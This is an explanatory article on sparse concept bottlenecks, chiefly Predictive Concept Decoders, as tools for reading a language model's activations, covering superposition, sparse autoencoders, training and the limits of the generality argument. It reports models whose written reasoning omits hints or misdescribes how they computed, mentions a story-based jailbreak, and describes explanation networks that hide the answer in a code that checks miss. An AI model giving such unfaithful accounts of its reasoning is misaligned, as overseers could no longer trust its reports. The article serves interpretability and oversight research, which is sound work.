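# Sparse concept bottlenecks as explanations of language models

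## Background: explaining a language model through a short list of concepts

A sparse concept bottleneck is a tool for explaining what happens inside a language model. An encoder network compresses the internal state of the model under study (the subject model) into a short list of active concepts. A second language model, the decoder, then answers questions about the subject model from that list alone. The clearest example is the Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD), which Huang, Choi and colleagues built at the research lab Transluce and described in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025). They tried it on questions such as whether a model is about to comply with a disguised request for bomb-making instructions.

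Models give poor accounts of how they work, so asking the subject model directly would be simpler but unreliable. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an example. Anthropic's model Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. When a user asks how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people write, but had to find its own way of doing the sums.

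Experiments with planted hints give a rough measure of how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put hints into 498 multiple-choice questions, ran twelve open-weight reasoning models on them, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The exact rates are uncertain, since Young also reports that three automated ways of classifying the same cases differ by up to 12.9 percentage points.

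Written reasoning can also contain nothing false and still not show which steps affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took a model's solution to a geometry problem and restarted the model many times from each step to see how often it reached the same final answer. Two of the steps were almost identically worded remarks about a possible error. One did not change the chance of reaching that answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

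### Activations and directions

An explanation that does not rely on the model's own words has to start from its computation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces an activation for each token, a vector of numbers that the next layer takes as input. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the subject model of the PCD experiments, this vector has 4,096 entries. The model has 32 layers, so it produces about 131,000 activation values per token, or about 13 million for a prompt of a hundred tokens.

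None of these numbers has a label. One might take them one at a time and look for the texts that make each of them large, but a single entry (a "neuron") often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all 4,096 entries, and the dot product of an activation with that pattern gives one score for how strongly the pattern is present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the underlying assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as a sum:

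activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Each a is a direction, and each z measures how strongly the text has some property, such as being about cats or sounding happy. The activation for a text about a happy cat would include the cat direction plus the happy direction. A concept here means one such direction that a network has learned; many papers call this a "feature". A given concept may or may not match an idea that a person would recognise.

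A neuron can respond to several concepts even when the concepts themselves don't overlap. For example, if two concept directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, every neuron responds to both concepts. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation separates the two again with no loss. Concepts must overlap when a layer holds more of them than it has dimensions, since a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. Packing more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions is called superposition.

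Storing several concepts in one number can work because most concepts are absent from most texts. In the smallest example that Shi and colleagues work through, a single number has to store two concepts, each present in a text independently with a small probability p. Let +1 stand for "written in French", −1 for "mentions a dog", and 0 for neither. The scheme fails only on French texts that mention a dog, where the two values cancel and both concepts seem absent. If p is 1%, that happens in one text in 10,000. Using the number only for French and always guessing "no dog" would fail on one text in 100. But recovering both concepts this accurately requires treating positive and negative values separately, which is a nonlinear operation. The best linear readout recovers only half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are.

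In theory, the same trick works on a large scale. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k concepts are active at once, linear readouts can approximately recover all of them from a layer whose width is on the order of k² times the logarithm of the total number of concepts. So for a fixed k, squaring the number of concepts only doubles the sufficient width.

How much trained networks use this is less certain. Elhage and colleagues set out the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) using very small networks, and found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Templeton and colleagues later extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats that number, which is far above the model's dimension, as a sign of superposition. But the number is weaker evidence than it seems, because whoever trains the extraction tool decides in advance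 how many directions it can learn.

### Two ancestors of the PCD

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wanted predictors that a specialist could correct. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the form f(g(x)). The function g maps an input x, such as a knee x-ray, to estimates of concepts that people have named and labelled in the training data, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The function f maps those estimates to the final prediction, here the severity of arthritis. Since f receives only the concept estimates, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can change that value and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on x-rays with ten concepts and a severity scale from 0 to 3. Replacing two of the estimates with their true values cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about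 0.3.

Someone has to choose the concepts and label the data with them, but fully labelled data rarely exist, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred works on CBMs. Correcting concept values by hand works only if the value named "bone spur" tracks bone spurs. When Koh and colleagues trained a model that gave the concept labels very little weight, replacing its concept values with the true ones made its predictions slightly worse. If the set of concepts is incomplete, the model loses accuracy, or the missing information leaks through concept values whose names do not mention it.

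A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a concept dictionary, which is a large set of directions, from a trained model's activations without using labels. For each activation, it computes a score for every direction, sets most of the scores to zero, and adds up the remaining directions in proportion to their scores to rebuild the original activation. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector, with either a penalty on the scores or a hard cap on how many can be nonzero. The hope is that the best way to rebuild an activation from a few parts is to find the parts the model uses. After training, a person or another language model describes each direction by looking at the texts where it is most active.

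An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when most of its dictionary is wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some common and most rare, and tested whether SAEs would recover them. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of top scores for each activation, recovered 43%, and it recovered nearly all of them in an easier test where every direction was equally common.

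The PCD takes its bottleneck from the CBM, so the decoder receives information about the activations only through the concept list. It follows the SAE in using an unlabelled dictionary, with 32,768 directions for Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and in keeping only the highest-scoring directions, 16 per token in the main version. The training goal is new. Huang and colleagues train the encoder and decoder together to predict the text that comes next, rather than to rebuild the activation, and then train the decoder further to answer questions.

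A CBM is a standalone predictor, while a PCD explains another model. In a CBM the prediction is computed from the concepts, so editing a concept shows how much the prediction depended on it. The subject model of a PCD produces its output without using the concept list, and only the decoder's answer is computed from the list. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes a similar distinction for written reasoning, which counts as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the stated reasoning and not through a shortcut around it. A CBM rules out such a shortcut by construction, whereas a PCD leaves the subject model's whole computation outside the list. Koh and colleagues had already warned that when researchers read concepts off a finished model and have no way to intervene on them, the resulting interpretations are "suggestive but fraught".

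### Readable, traceable, faithful

People who call an explanation "interpretable" may mean that it is readable, traceable, or faithful. An explanation is readable if a person can understand it. It is traceable, or auditable, if a person can follow it back to a small set of intermediate items and check each one. It is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition from Jacovi and Goldberg quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026).

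Claude's account of carrying the one is easy to read but describes a method that Claude did not use. Lists of concepts can fail in the same way. Korznikov and colleagues held parts of their SAEs at or near random starting values throughout training. The resulting concepts still scored 0.87 on an automated test of how closely written descriptions matched them, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A description that matches its concept closely is therefore poor evidence that the subject model uses the direction it describes.

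One of the PCD's own examples is traceable but not very readable. The decoder has to identify the gender that the subject model assumes for a user who asks about hormonal imbalances, after a system prompt implies that the user is male. Anyone can look up the relevant active concepts, but their descriptions are about the token "Jeff" in names or places and the name "Luis" in various contexts, so the reader has to guess that the two names stand for maleness.

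A trail can also be short and fairly readable without our knowing whether it is faithful. Huang and colleagues gave Llama 50 harmful requests, which it refused, typically citing the user's safety. The decoder named legal liability as the concern about half the time, and a concept whose description mentions legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. This is evidence that the subject model represents something legal, but it does not show that this caused the refusals. Huang and colleagues concede that it is hard to construct an experiment that tests the reason directly.

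Anthropic ran a causal test on a simpler question, the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Swapping the internal "Texas" concepts for "California" ones changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento. Shi and colleagues grade claims about concepts on a six-level scale. This kind of result ranks near the top, and merely finding that an activation encodes a concept ranks at the bottom.

Information about the subject model can survive, and even improve, when traceability goes. One of the PCD tests uses a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving forbidden instructions, in which three fictional characters tell a story one word at a time. Removing the bottleneck, so that the decoder receives the full activations, more than triples the rate at which it recognises the dangerous request. Those answers are more often right about what the subject model is doing, but nobody can trace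 them to anything smaller than the whole activation. (Being right about the behaviour is still less than being faithful about the reasons for it.)

### The two claims

The bottleneck is used despite that drawback because the decoder is itself a language model, and if it could read everything, it might compose a likely answer from its general knowledge. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) warns that written explanations of activations can include plausible details that the activation does not support. The post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, by one of the PCD's authors, says the bottleneck is meant to keep the answers grounded in the subject model's representations.

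The case for the design rests on two more specific claims. The generality claim is that an encoder that never receives the question has to produce a list useful for many different questions. The inspectability claim is that a person can check what an answer is based on, because only a few concepts reach the decoder. Both claims could be true of a PCD that misstates why the subject model acted as it did. Generality and inspectability are also in tension, because a longer list can cover more questions but is harder for a person to check.

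## How the encoder and decoder are built and trained

At each token, the encoder converts the highest concept scores back into a vector, which the decoder takes as input in place of a word.

### From activation to concepts and back to a vector

Huang and colleagues write the encoder as one equation, which applies to each token separately:

a′ = W_emb(TopK(W_enc a + b_enc))

Here a is the subject model's activation, a column of 4,096 numbers. W_enc has 32,768 rows, one for each concept. Each row is a direction whose dot product with the activation gives the concept's score. The vector b_enc adds a learned constant to each score, which makes some concepts easier to activate than others. TopK keeps the k largest scores, with k = 16 in the main version, and sets the rest to zero. W_emb has one column of 4,096 numbers for each concept. Multiplying W_emb by the remaining scores adds up the columns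 of the concepts TopK kept, each weighted by its score.

The result, a′, has as many entries as a but need not resemble it. An SAE's last matrix is trained to reconstruct the original activation, whereas W_emb can produce any vector that helps the decoder. The two matrices hold about 134 million numbers each.

A toy version has six concepts, k = 2, and activations of two numbers each. The table shows how it processes two tokens, with activations (3, 1) and (2, 1).

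| Concept | Row of W_enc | b_enc | Score for (3, 1) | After TopK | Score for (2, 1) | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | 0 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Concepts 1 and 3 are kept for both tokens. Suppose these concepts' columns in W_emb are (0, 2) and (2, −1). For the activation (3, 1), the encoder's output is 3 × (0, 2) + 4 × (2, −1) = (8, 2). For (2, 1), it is 2 × (0, 2) + 3 × (2, −1) = (6, 1).

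The surviving entries keep their numerical strengths, so the decoder receives different vectors for two tokens with the same active concepts. A person who looks only at which concepts are active would see no difference between the tokens. The strengths are nearly always positive, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found for reasonable choices of k when they used the same top-k rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

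The calculation does not use the written descriptions of the concepts. Someone might look at the texts where concept 3 scores highly and label it "legal matters", but the decoder receives a multiple of (2, −1) added to a multiple of (0, 2), not that phrase. Changing the label to "cooking" would not change any answer. When Huang and colleagues write that the decoder "reads this list", they are referring to this sum of re-embedded vectors. A human auditor works from descriptions of when each concept is active, which depends on W_enc, while the decoder works from the columns of W_emb.

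The limit of 16 applies to each token separately, so up to 256 concept scores can pass through the bottleneck for a 16-token passage, and up to 1,600 for a 100-token prompt.

### A decoder made from the subject model

The decoder starts as a copy of the subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Huang and colleagues keep the copied weights fixed and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a common way to adjust a large model with less compute. The adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a weight matrix, so training adjusts far fewer numbers. Changing the rank, which is the width of the thin matrices, had no clear effect on how interpretable the encoder's concepts were.

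The encoder reads activations at layer 15, about halfway through the subject model. The decoder receives the re-embedded vectors at layer 0, where word vectors normally enter, followed by the question as ordinary text. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) introduced this way of inserting activations in *LatentQA*. They trained a language model, called a LatentQA decoder here, to answer questions about another model's full activations, with no sparse bottleneck in between. They chose layers 15 and 0 after comparing several options. They reason that middle layers contain the richest information about meaning, and that writing at layer 0 leaves the decoder as many layers as possible to process it.

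However, an activation from layer 15 doesn't look like a word vector. Pan and colleagues blame this mismatch for the brittleness of earlier methods, which inserted activations into a copy of the model that hadn't been trained to process them. A trained decoder can learn to handle the unfamiliar input. In a PCD, W_emb can also learn to produce vectors that suit layer 0.

These settings are from the December 2025 version. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Huang and colleagues describe the same method and findings, with no changed numbers.

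### Pretraining on web text

Nobody has a large collection of activations labelled with correct explanations, so Huang and colleagues treat interpretability as prediction. They argue that a system that understands a model's activations should be able to predict what the model will do, and anyone can check those predictions against what the model actually does. Their first training stage therefore needs only text, which they take from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages.

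They cut each passage into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each. The subject model processes the prefix and the middle. The encoder converts the activations at the 16 middle tokens into 16 re-embedded vectors, and the decoder has to predict the suffix from them, one token at a time. It receives neither the prefix nor the middle as text. The loss is

L = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, a′₁, …, a′₁₆), summed over t = 1 to 16

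where sₜ is the suffix token at position t and p is the probability that the decoder gives it. If the decoder gives the right token a probability of 25%, that token adds 1.39 to the loss. At 50% it adds 0.69. Training adjusts the adapter, W_enc, b_enc and W_emb together to lower the total, while the subject model itself never changes.

For example, a passage's prefix might introduce a fraud trial, its middle might describe the defendant entering the courtroom, and its suffix might begin "The judge then sentenced". To predict "sentenced", the decoder has the words "The judge then" and the encoded middle. The suffix words so far act as a question, roughly "given that the text goes on like this, what comes next?", and the next token is the answer. Only the decoder receives these words, just as only the decoder will later receive real questions. The encoder has to choose its concepts without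 them, and the generality claim depends on this. For the first suffix token there is no question, so the decoder has only the vectors.

The decoder can predict much of any suffix from the grammar and general knowledge it has from the start, so the encoder can lower the loss only by supplying information the decoder could not predict. This information probably helps most early in the suffix, before the visible words make the subject clear.

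The loss rewards any information that helps predict the suffix, whether the subject model inferred it or it was already in the text. For example, knowing that the middle included the word "courtroom" helps predict the suffix, regardless of how the subject model processed that word. Pan and colleagues had a similar problem with their own training data, where an instruction such as "Be a pirate" comes before an ordinary request. An activation still carries traces of its own token, so a decoder could recover the instruction's words directly from the instruction's activations. To prevent this, they sometimes gave the decoder only the request's activations, which hold information about the instruction only because the model's attention mechanism carried it there. PCD pretraining hides the prefix in the same way, but not the middle. Many of the resulting concepts seem to track particular words,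 such as one whose description is about "purse" and "handbag" and another about "jeans" and "denim".

The decoder is trained to predict the text that actually came next on the web page, which may differ from what the subject model would have written. Huang and colleagues expected better results from training the decoder to match the subject model's next-token probabilities. In a comparison on 18 million tokens, that version's scores for concept interpretability seemed to level off sooner, so they kept the web text. Pretraining therefore ties the concepts to the subject model's behaviour only indirectly, through activations that help predict web text.

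Huang and colleagues insert the standard opening of a Llama conversation, including the marker that begins the user's turn, before every web passage. The subject model therefore processes each passage as if a user had typed it. This makes the web text more like the input the PCD receives later, because the activations in their tests on jailbreaks and hidden hints also come from the user's message.

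The longest main run covered 72 million tokens, which is small by the standards of SAEs. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, with 16 million concepts, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. But each step of PCD training takes a lot of compute, because the error signal has to travel back through a decoder with eight billion parameters before it reaches the encoder.

### Dead concepts

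Top-k selection can prevent some concepts from improving during training. When a concept misses the top 16, its score becomes zero, and slightly changing its direction doesn't affect the decoder's prediction. The prediction loss therefore gives no signal about how to improve it. Concepts that are often active keep improving, but those that never reach the top 16, which researchers call dead, stay as they are and may never become active again.

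In the 72-million-token run without a remedy, nearly a third of the dictionary (roughly 10,000 concepts) died. The share can be much higher in SAEs. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead concepts when they took no countermeasures, and they cite an SAE by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million concepts were alive.

Gao and colleagues brought the share down to 7% in their largest SAE with two changes. They started the encoder's directions off as copies of the directions used for rebuilding, and they added an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective, that gives dead concepts a job. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which adapts the idea to concepts spread over several layers, has it in the form

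L_aux = Σ ‖e − ê‖², summed over layers

where e is the part of the target that the live concepts failed to rebuild, and ê is an attempt to rebuild that leftover part from the highest-scoring dead concepts. A dead concept then gets a signal that points towards something useful, namely whatever the others have missed.

This remedy doesn't carry over easily to a PCD, which has no rebuilt activation and so no leftover error of this kind. Measuring what the dead concepts could add to a prediction would require running the decoder again with those concepts switched on. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would double the number of forward and backward passes through the decoder, and they did not try it. They tried scaling all concept directions to the same length, in case long directions were crowding out short ones. They also tried starting with far more active concepts per token and gradually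 lowering the number over the first tenth of training. Neither change reduced the number of dead concepts.

What worked was a direct push on the scores. At each step, an auxiliary loss picks out up to 500 dead concepts and falls as their scores rise. Up to a constant factor, it is

L_aux = −ε Σ (W_enc a + b_enc)ᵢ, summed over the selected dead concepts i

with ε = 0.0001. Lowering this loss moves each selected direction a little towards the current activation a. After enough of these nudges a concept reaches the top 16 for some token, and from then on the prediction loss can shape it. With this term, more than 90% of the dictionary stays active. The results were not very sensitive to the exact values of ε or the number of concepts selected.

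The push is cruder than the SAE remedy because it makes a dead concept more likely to be active whether or not the concept would help the decoder. So the 90% figure measures how much of the dictionary is in use, and a revived concept may still be poor. Concepts that are active more often generally get better description scores, and many of the dead ones scored badly.

A concept can also count as dead without being completely inactive. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that trains SAEs on artificial activations, reports that some designs had more dead concepts when only about 15 could be active at once, even with an auxiliary loss. Most of these concepts were occasionally active, but too rarely to meet the cut-off. The PCD has a similar limit of 16, although its training objective is different.

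### Finetuning on questions about users

After pretraining, the decoder can continue a web page from encoded activations, but it has not been trained to answer questions about them. It is then trained to do so on SynthSys, a dataset about what a model assumes about its user. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the dataset for *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* from 80 user attributes, such as gender or how often the person exercises, with 3 to 20 possible values each. Every example pairs a system prompt that reveals one value with a user prompt whose answer depends on it. In one example, the system prompt describes someone "who fits in exercise a few times each month", and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

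The subject model may ignore what it was told in the system prompt, so Choi and colleagues check each example against the model's "revealed belief", the value that its answers imply. If someone asks what to wear to a friend's wedding and the model recommends a dress, it has probably assumed that the user is a woman. They sample two answers from the subject model for each example, and another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges which value each answer implies. It judges each answer up to ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and the averages give a probability for each value.

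An example stays in the dataset only if the model gives the value in the system prompt the highest probability, and that probability is more than 0.01 higher than when the model receives the user prompt alone. The comparison is needed because models have default assumptions. Llama tends to assume that users are American, so an answer suited to an American shows little about whether the system prompt had any effect. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 78,964 examples remain. Choi and colleagues keep six attributes out of the training set for testing: gender, age group, religion, region, employment status and marital status.

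In this second stage, Huang and colleagues freeze the encoder and train only the decoder. The subject model processes a SynthSys conversation, the encoder passes its usual 16 concepts per token to the decoder, and the decoder learns to answer a question about the user. Because the encoder no longer changes, the questions cannot influence which concepts it picks out, and any descriptions of the concepts written after pretraining still apply.

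The filter keeps only examples in which the model's belief agrees with the system prompt, so a decoder that reports what the text said about the user would get the same training answers right as one that reports what the model believes. Choi and colleagues tested their LatentQA decoder, trained on SynthSys without a bottleneck, on real conversations with users who had stated their gender in a survey. It matched the users' stated gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. This is some evidence that the decoder picks up the model's belief, but it isn't conclusive, because a decoder that began as a copy of the subject model might draw the same mistaken inference from the same clues.

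The SynthSys questions are also narrow. They are about users and do not train the decoder to recognise jailbreaks or hidden hints, so the PCD has to generalise to those subjects from questions about people and from web text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) criticises earlier LatentQA decoders, including the one by Choi and colleagues, for this narrowness and trains on a wider range of tasks. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) keeps both of the PCD's types of training data and adds others. Its decoder for the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6 is trained on 37.5% questions about users, 37.5% prediction of web text, 20% prediction of model responses and 5% prediction of the next step in a chain of reasoning. That decoder has no sparse bottleneck, but a quarter of its training examples require it to predict a model's output, which the PCD's pretraining never does.

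## Why hiding the question should make the explanation general

Because the PCD's encoder never receives the question, Huang and colleagues conclude that it "must produce a general-purpose" explanation. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The list depends only on the subject model's activations.
2. The decoder learns about those activations only from the list.
3. During training, the decoder has to answer many different questions.
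4. So the encoder can lower its average loss only by sending information that helps with many questions.

The architecture guarantees that the list depends only on the activations and that the decoder gets information about the activations only through the list. Whether the questions are varied enough depends on the training data. The conclusion also assumes that training gets close to the best possible encoder and that the list is too short to hold everything.

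### The argument as an average loss

Let a stand for the activations, q for a question, y for its correct answer, E for the encoder, D for the decoder and ℓ for the loss on one answer. Training looks for the E and D that minimise

average of ℓ(D(E(a), q), y), over the pairs of a and q that occur in training

Now hold the decoder fixed and consider a single a. An encoder that doesn't receive the question (a blind encoder) has to choose one list z for every question that might come up. The lowest loss it can reach is

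minimum over z of [ Σ p(q | a) ℓ(D(z, q), y) ], summed over q

where p(q | a) is the probability that question q comes up with activations a. An encoder that receives the question can choose a new list each time, so the minimum moves inside the sum:

Σ p(q | a) [ minimum over z of ℓ(D(z, q), y) ], summed over q

The second loss is never higher than the first, because an encoder that sees the question can still use the same list for every question. Hiding the question therefore never lowers the training loss and usually raises it.

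The question-aware encoder can also easily reach a low loss by encoding only the answer. For yes/no questions it needs just two lists, one for "yes" and one for "no". The decoder then repeats the answer, and a person inspecting the list learns nothing about what in the activations supports the answer.

Even if the PCD's encoder received the question, it might have little success with this trick, because a single linear layer can't do much reasoning. Hiding the question matters more for stronger encoders, such as a transformer that combines information from several tokens, which Huang and colleagues suggest trying.

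Hiding the question from a document compressor can make its output less useful. *Beyond Compressing Everything* (2026) describes a tool that shortens a long document by a factor of 32 after receiving the user's question. The tool performed best with the true question. When it received only a generic instruction to preserve all potentially useful information, it still beat two competitors that compress without the question on four datasets.

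### A worked example

Suppose the activations determine four independent yes/no facts about a conversation. Each is equally likely to be true or false, and the list has room for two of them.

| Question | How often it comes up | Accuracy with a blind encoder | Accuracy with a question-aware encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user want computer code? | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Is the user a beginner? | 30% | 100% | 100% |
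| Is the user in a hurry? | 15% | 50% | 100% |
| Is this a disguised request for something dangerous? | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Weighted average | | 90% | 100% |

The blind encoder does best by always sending the two facts that come up most often, and the decoder guesses the others. The average accuracy is then 0.5 + 0.3 + ½ × (0.15 + 0.05) = 90%, and no other use of two yes/no signals does better. Sending the fact about danger instead of the one about beginners would lower the average to 77.5%.

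The encoder is as general as it can be, but the decoder still does no better than chance on the question that matters most for safety. To make the encoder send the fact about danger, a designer would have to weight mistakes on that question more than six times as heavily as other mistakes.

The problem is worse when dangerous requests are rare, as they are in practice. If disguised dangerous requests make up only 1% of the total, a decoder that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time but misses all of them. Sending the fact would then raise average accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points when half of all requests are dangerous.

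In other ways the example is too pessimistic. Its encoder sends the same two facts about every conversation, whereas top-k selection can pick different concepts each time, so a concept for explosives takes up no room in a conversation about cakes. One fact can also help with many questions. Whether a request is dangerous affects whether the model refuses, what tone it takes and which words come next. If twenty questions each come up 2% of the time and all depend on the same fact, that fact helps the encoder as much as one that answers a single question asked 40% of the time. The best reason to expect something like an explanation from a blind encoder is that it gains most from facts on which many answers depend.

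### Explanations that secretly encode the answer

Earlier work on explaining classifiers also found encoders that send only the answer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train two networks together. A selector picks a few parts of an input, such as pixels in an image, and a predictor classifies the input from those parts alone. The selected parts are supposed to explain the classification because they were enough to make it.

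One of these methods, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. One pixel can't show which digit an image contains. The selector had classified the image itself and encoded the result in the position of the pixel, which the classifier trained with it had learned to read. To show this, Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to a separate network that had learned to classify images from randomly chosen pixels and had never trained with the selector. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

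They also prove that if the image fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as labels, the best selector under the training objective, which penalizes the number of pixels selected, picks at most one.

The selector never received the label, but it could infer the label from the image, and the question was always "which digit is this?" Hiding the question achieves nothing if it never changes, so the argument for generality depends heavily on how varied the questions are.

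Text classifiers can develop the same kind of code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector that picks the first word of a review for one label and the last word for the other, so the predictor only has to check which end of the review the word came from. The paper also tests giving the selector the label a classifier predicted from the full text, and warns that this makes such codes more likely. The two networks could, for instance, come to use full stops for positive reviews and commas for negative ones. A selector of this kind picked out ". looks", "no" and "no" from a beer review that included "looks pretty gross, actually, like swamp water".

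Both papers change the training to prevent the code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network to predict the label from the words the selector left out. The selector is trained to make this network fail, so it has to include the words that carry the evidence. Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on random selections, so that it never learns the selector's patterns. On the digits, their method reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with the independent network.

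A PCD has neither safeguard. Its encoder and decoder train together, as L2X's selector and predictor did, and only the changing questions keep the encoder from passing the answer to the decoder in code. They rule out a code for one fixed answer, but the encoder could still use a code that covers the answers to many common questions.

An independent network doesn't detect every code either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a way to encode the label in ten words of a film review by choosing words statistically associated with that label. Jethani and colleagues' independent network classified these selections with 83.7% accuracy, so the test did not flag them.

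A PCD's encoder receives neither the question nor the answer, which guarantees that its list contains no more information about the answer than the activations did. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that an explanation method that receives the true label can select evidence that predicts the label better than the whole input does. Suppose a patient's notes imply a 55% chance of readmission to hospital. A method that knows the patient was readmitted could drop "denies" from "denies chest pain" and make the chance look like 80%. A method that sees only the input can't, on average, select evidence that predicts the label better than the whole input does, although it can still overstate its own prediction in particular cases.

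### Speakers who see the listener's alternatives

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described signalling games, in which a speaker observes something and sends a signal, and a listener acts on the signal. In one common version, the listener has to pick a target out of several objects. The speaker may see only the target or some of the other objects too, and *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of experiments in which neural networks play such games, calls this choice a fundamental design decision.

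*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) explains why it matters whether a tool that describes activations sees the alternatives its listener must choose between. A speaker who sees the alternatives can tailor the message to them, so "red" is enough if the target is a red circle and the only alternative is a blue circle. A speaker who sees only the target has to send a message that distinguishes it from the alternatives a listener typically faces.

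A question to a PCD has the same role as the alternatives a speaker must distinguish a target from. If someone asks whether the model assumes the user is male or female, an encoder that saw the question could send only the information the decoder needs to choose between those two answers. The PCD's encoder does not see the question, so it is like a speaker who sees the target but not the alternatives.

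Experiments show that a signal needs little meaning when the speaker sees the alternatives. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) trained pairs of networks on a game in which both see the same two photographs. The sender picks one of 100 symbols to tell the receiver which photograph is the target. After training, the pairs succeeded every time on new photographs and 95% of the time on images of random noise, which contain no objects to name. When Bouchacourt and Baroni made the other noise image the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. The symbols apparently described some low-level difference between the two images.

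Giving the two networks different views did not fix this. In another version of the game, the receiver saw different photographs of the same kinds of object, so a message about one beaver had to work for another. Pairs trained on this version still succeeded on noise 87% of the time.

Requiring each message to cover more objects worked better. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (Mu and Goodman, 2021) compared networks trained to describe a single object with networks trained to describe sets, such as ten different red triangles among ten distractors. Both were then tested on a game in which the two players see different examples of the same concept. On simple shapes, networks trained on sets scored 90%, while networks trained on single objects scored 50%, which is chance, compared with 98% in their own game.

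In the set game, the speaker saw the same pictures as the listener, and its messages became general even though nothing was hidden from it. Showing the two players different pictures also made messages more systematic for photographs of birds, but not for shapes. This suggests that the case for the PCD's explanations being general depends more on the range of its training questions than on hiding each question.

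### General over which questions?

Huang and colleagues freeze the encoder before introducing questions about users, so the only questions that shape it are about how web text continues. The argument therefore shows at most that the list should be general across continuations of web text. The answer to a question such as "is the assistant hiding something from the user?" may depend on facts that rarely help predict those continuations.

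The encoder still has some information about its training questions. After a passage about a fraud trial, the continuation is probably about the trial too. The encoder doesn't receive the exact words, but it can favour concepts that help with what usually comes next. The formula above weights each question by p(q | a), its probability given the activations, so a question that people would rarely ask about such a passage counts for little, even if it is common elsewhere.

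The choice of wrong options in signalling games has a similar effect. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), the listener's wrong options were sometimes random objects and sometimes objects that often appear alongside the target in photographs. This choice affected how the networks learned and how they organised their language.

Training also encourages an encoder to leave out information the decoder already has. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) gave a sender network an 8-bit number and showed a receiver network some of the bits. The receiver had to output the whole number. Successful senders transmitted little more than the missing bits. In a second game, the networks had to sort images of two handwritten digits into between 2 and 100 classes. The messages contained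 little more information than was needed to name the class, and Kharitonov and colleagues infer that the sender classified the images and sent the label.

The tendency may be weaker in general. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.57 between the information content of messages and task success, but does not count this as strict minimisation.

A PCD's list may therefore be a poor account on its own. A fact the decoder can infer from its general knowledge or the question is not worth one of the 16 places, even if a person reading the list would need it.

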